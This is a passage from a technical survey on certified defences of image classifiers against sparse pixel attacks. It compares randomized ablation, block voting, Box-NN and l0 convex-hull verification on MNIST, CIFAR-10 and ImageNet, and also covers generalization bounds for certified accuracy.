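Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use one network instead of many. They make thousands of copies of the image, keep a random set of e pixels in each, and mark the rest as missing. The network classifies every copy, and the most common class becomes the final prediction.

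The certificate depends on how many copies contain a changed pixel. There are C(d, e) ways to choose the pixels to keep, and C(d − k, e) of them avoid all k pixels that the attacker changed. The share of copies that contain at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e) / C(d, e)

All other copies are the same before and after the attack, so the network gives the same answers on them. The attack can therefore change the share of copies assigned to any class by at most Δ. If the winning class has a share p and

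p − Δ > 1/2

then it keeps its majority under every attack within the budget.

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, e = 45 and k = 8, Δ is 0.38, so a certificate for eight changes requires the winning class to have more than 88% of the copies. At k = 12, Δ exceeds one half, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random ones and use a lower confidence limit. Their certificates hold with 95% confidence, whereas those from block voting are certain.

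The condition p − Δ > 1/2 is stricter than necessary when the other votes are divided among many classes. The winner is safe if its share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. Suppose the winner has 70% of the copies and the runner-up has 5%. With e = 45 on MNIST, ignoring sampling error, the first rule certifies three changed pixels and the second certifies six. Levine and Feizi proved both rules but used the first in their experiments, because bounding the shares of many classes at once adds estimation error.

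Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimated the classes' shares jointly and used a slightly sharper form of the second rule. They proved that no method can certify a larger budget from these shares without more information about the network. With e = 50 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at k = 5 rose from 61.0% to 63.6%, and nearly all of the gain came from estimating the shares jointly. The gain can be much larger when the network receives fewer pixels. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests with e = 15, the median certified budget (the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50%) rose from 3 to 10 pixels.

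Certificates designed for dense attacks give weak guarantees against sparse ones. An l2 certificate covers any change to k colour pixels if its radius is at least √(3k). Jia and colleagues converted certificates from Gaussian smoothing, a standard l2 method that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. On CIFAR-10, the converted certificates covered 11.8% of images against one changed pixel and none against four. Randomised ablation with the original estimates certified 70.4% against one pixel and 64.6% against four.

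### Blocks or random subsets

For a given number of pixels per classifier, random subsets expose fewer votes to the attacker than disjoint blocks. With 45 of 784 pixels per vote and k = 8, the attacker can reach 38% of the votes under ablation and about 46% with blocks. The difference arises because several changed pixels can fall in the same random subset. Mesterharm and colleagues proved that using all subsets of a given size is optimal in this respect. In practice, however, block voting does about as well or better. The table shows each method at the setting with its largest median certified budget:

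| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, median budget | MNIST, clean | MNIST, median budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 78.3% | 7 | 96.7% | 8 |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues | 64.7% | 10 | 93.1% | 10 |
| FPA, plain vote | 62.4% | 11 | 95.8% | 9 |
| FPA, run-off | 62.4% | 13 | 87.2% | 12 |

Most of FPA's lead comes from the run-off. On CIFAR-10 at k = 13, a plain vote over 115 blocks certified 47.7% of images, compared with 47.5% for ablation with ten pixels per copy, using Jia and colleagues' certificate. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds with FPA and 5.4 seconds with ablation, because FPA needs only one evaluation per block, while ablation evaluates up to 100,000 copies of the image. FPA took about ten times as long as ablation to train, because it needs a separate network for every block.

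On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi kept 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in each copy. Clean accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an unprotected network, and the median certified budget was 16 pixels.

Certificates can greatly understate robustness. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's median certified budget was 8 pixels, while the Pointwise Attack required changing a median of 31 pixels to defeat the same classifier. The smallest successful attack on a typical image therefore changes between 9 and 31 pixels.

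### Nearest boxes

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes Box-NN, a classifier that learns a collection of labelled boxes. Each box specifies a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's ranges, and Box-NN outputs the label of the nearest box rather than taking a vote.

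Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most 1, so the arithmetic is the same as for block voting. If the nearest box is 5 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 32 away, the gap is 27. Each changed pixel reduces the gap by at most 2, so changing up to 13 pixels cannot change the predicted label.

Pal and colleagues report a median certified budget of 13 pixels for Box-NN on MNIST, compared with 12 for FPA. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the medians are 22 for Box-NN and 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. Box-NN does worse than the alternatives at small budgets. Its medians may also be one pixel too high, because the theorem requires the gap to be greater than 2k, while the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images where the gap equals 2k. A one-pixel correction would remove Box-NN's lead over FPA on MNIST.

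The design follows from a theorem about the data. If some classifier has robust error of at most δ at budget k, then at least one class has a fraction 1 − δ or more of its examples in a region of volume at most C·exp(−k²/d), where C depends on the classifier. The proof uses the same inequality of Talagrand as the results on product distributions. At k = 20 and d = 1,024 the exponential factor is still 0.68, so the theorem does not require the examples to be tightly clustered at budgets used in experiments. Pal and colleagues describe the method's main limitation as the difficulty of learning good boxes on more complex images.

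### Certifying an ordinary network

A verifier tries to prove that a network is robust on a given input, without changing how the network works. Many verifiers compute a range for each unit's value over all permitted inputs. This is harder for sparse attacks because the usual techniques work with convex sets, and the l0 ball is not convex.

In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the smallest convex set that contains the $\ell_0$ ball. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The set contains every input that stays within the pixel limits and whose fractions add up to at most k. This corrects the ordinary l1 limit's problem with mid-grey pixels, because a move from grey to black now counts as one full change.

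The largest effect on a linear function over this set is the sum of the k largest single-pixel effects. If the verifier ignores the pixel limits, the set's volume hardly grows in high dimensions, but the bound becomes k times the largest single-pixel effect. In the earlier example with weights (2, 1, 1, 1, −3) and k = 2, this raises the bound on the loss of margin from 4 to 6.

CoVerD is a verifier that gives exact answers for sparse attacks. With the exact bound, it ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, which use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. There appear to be no published certificates of this kind for sAT or sTRADES networks at k = 20.

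### Certified and adversarially trained networks

Certified and attacked accuracy can be compared on CIFAR-10 at k = 20. A plain FPA vote over 115 blocks has a certified accuracy of 40.0%, so its robust accuracy is at least that high. The accuracy of sAT under sAA is 36.2%, so its robust accuracy is at most 36.2%. Apart from sampling noise, FPA is therefore more robust than sAT at this budget, although its clean accuracy is 22 points lower. These results don't show whether FPA is also more robust than sTRADES, because the lower of the two upper limits for sTRADES, 46.7% from the patch attacks, is above 40.0%.

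Certificates also do well against a single 5×5 patch. With 180 blocks and the run-off, FPA certified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images against any change to 25 pixels, which includes any 5×5 patch. The sTRADES network trained on scattered pixels was only 26.7% accurate under the patch attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd also list two certified defences designed for patches, derandomised smoothing and BagCert, which reached certified accuracies of 57.7% and 60.0%. Both exceed the 55.9% accuracy under attack of the network trained on 5×5 patches, but their certificates cover only patches. For rectangles of 24 pixels, derandomised smoothing's certified accuracy ranged from 0% to 72.7% depending on the rectangle's shape, while FPA's was 41.6% for every shape.

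### From one input to new data

A certificate for one input does not show that the prediction is correct, or that the classifier will do well on other inputs. A constant classifier has a certificate for every input, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

Certified classifiers can also overfit. When Levine and Feizi kept 75 pixels in each copy of a CIFAR-10 image, their network classified 99.3% of the ablated training copies correctly but only 74.1% of the test copies. Certified accuracy on the training images would greatly overstate certified accuracy on new ones. The gap surprised them because training almost never uses the same set of pixels twice.

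Mesterharm and colleagues connect certificates to new data with a bound based on a separate test set. For each of m clean test examples, let its margin be the number of votes for the correct label minus the largest number for any other label. With disjoint blocks, an attacker who changes k coordinates can reduce the margin by at most 2k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error on fresh examples is therefore at most

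(share of test examples with margin ≤ 2k) + √( log(1/δ) / 2m )

The first term can be calculated without running an attack. The second is the usual allowance for sampling error, which applies because the test examples are independent and were not used in training.

In one of their experiments, 25 classifiers voted on whether a printed character was italic. The vote was wrong on about 6% of 5,248 clean test examples, and at most 10% of the examples had margins small enough for five changed features to overturn the vote. The sampling term is 1.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the robust error on new characters is at most about 12%. The same calculation for FPA's 40.0% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images gives a robust accuracy of at least 38.8% on new images from the same distribution. If a developer uses the test images to choose among ten values for the number of blocks, the sampling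 term rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

This bound needs far fewer examples than the one for truncated classifiers because it covers a single classifier, fixed before the test, rather than every classifier in a class. A developer could test a truncated linear classifier in the same way. However, the bound does not give the number of training examples needed to obtain a classifier with large margins.
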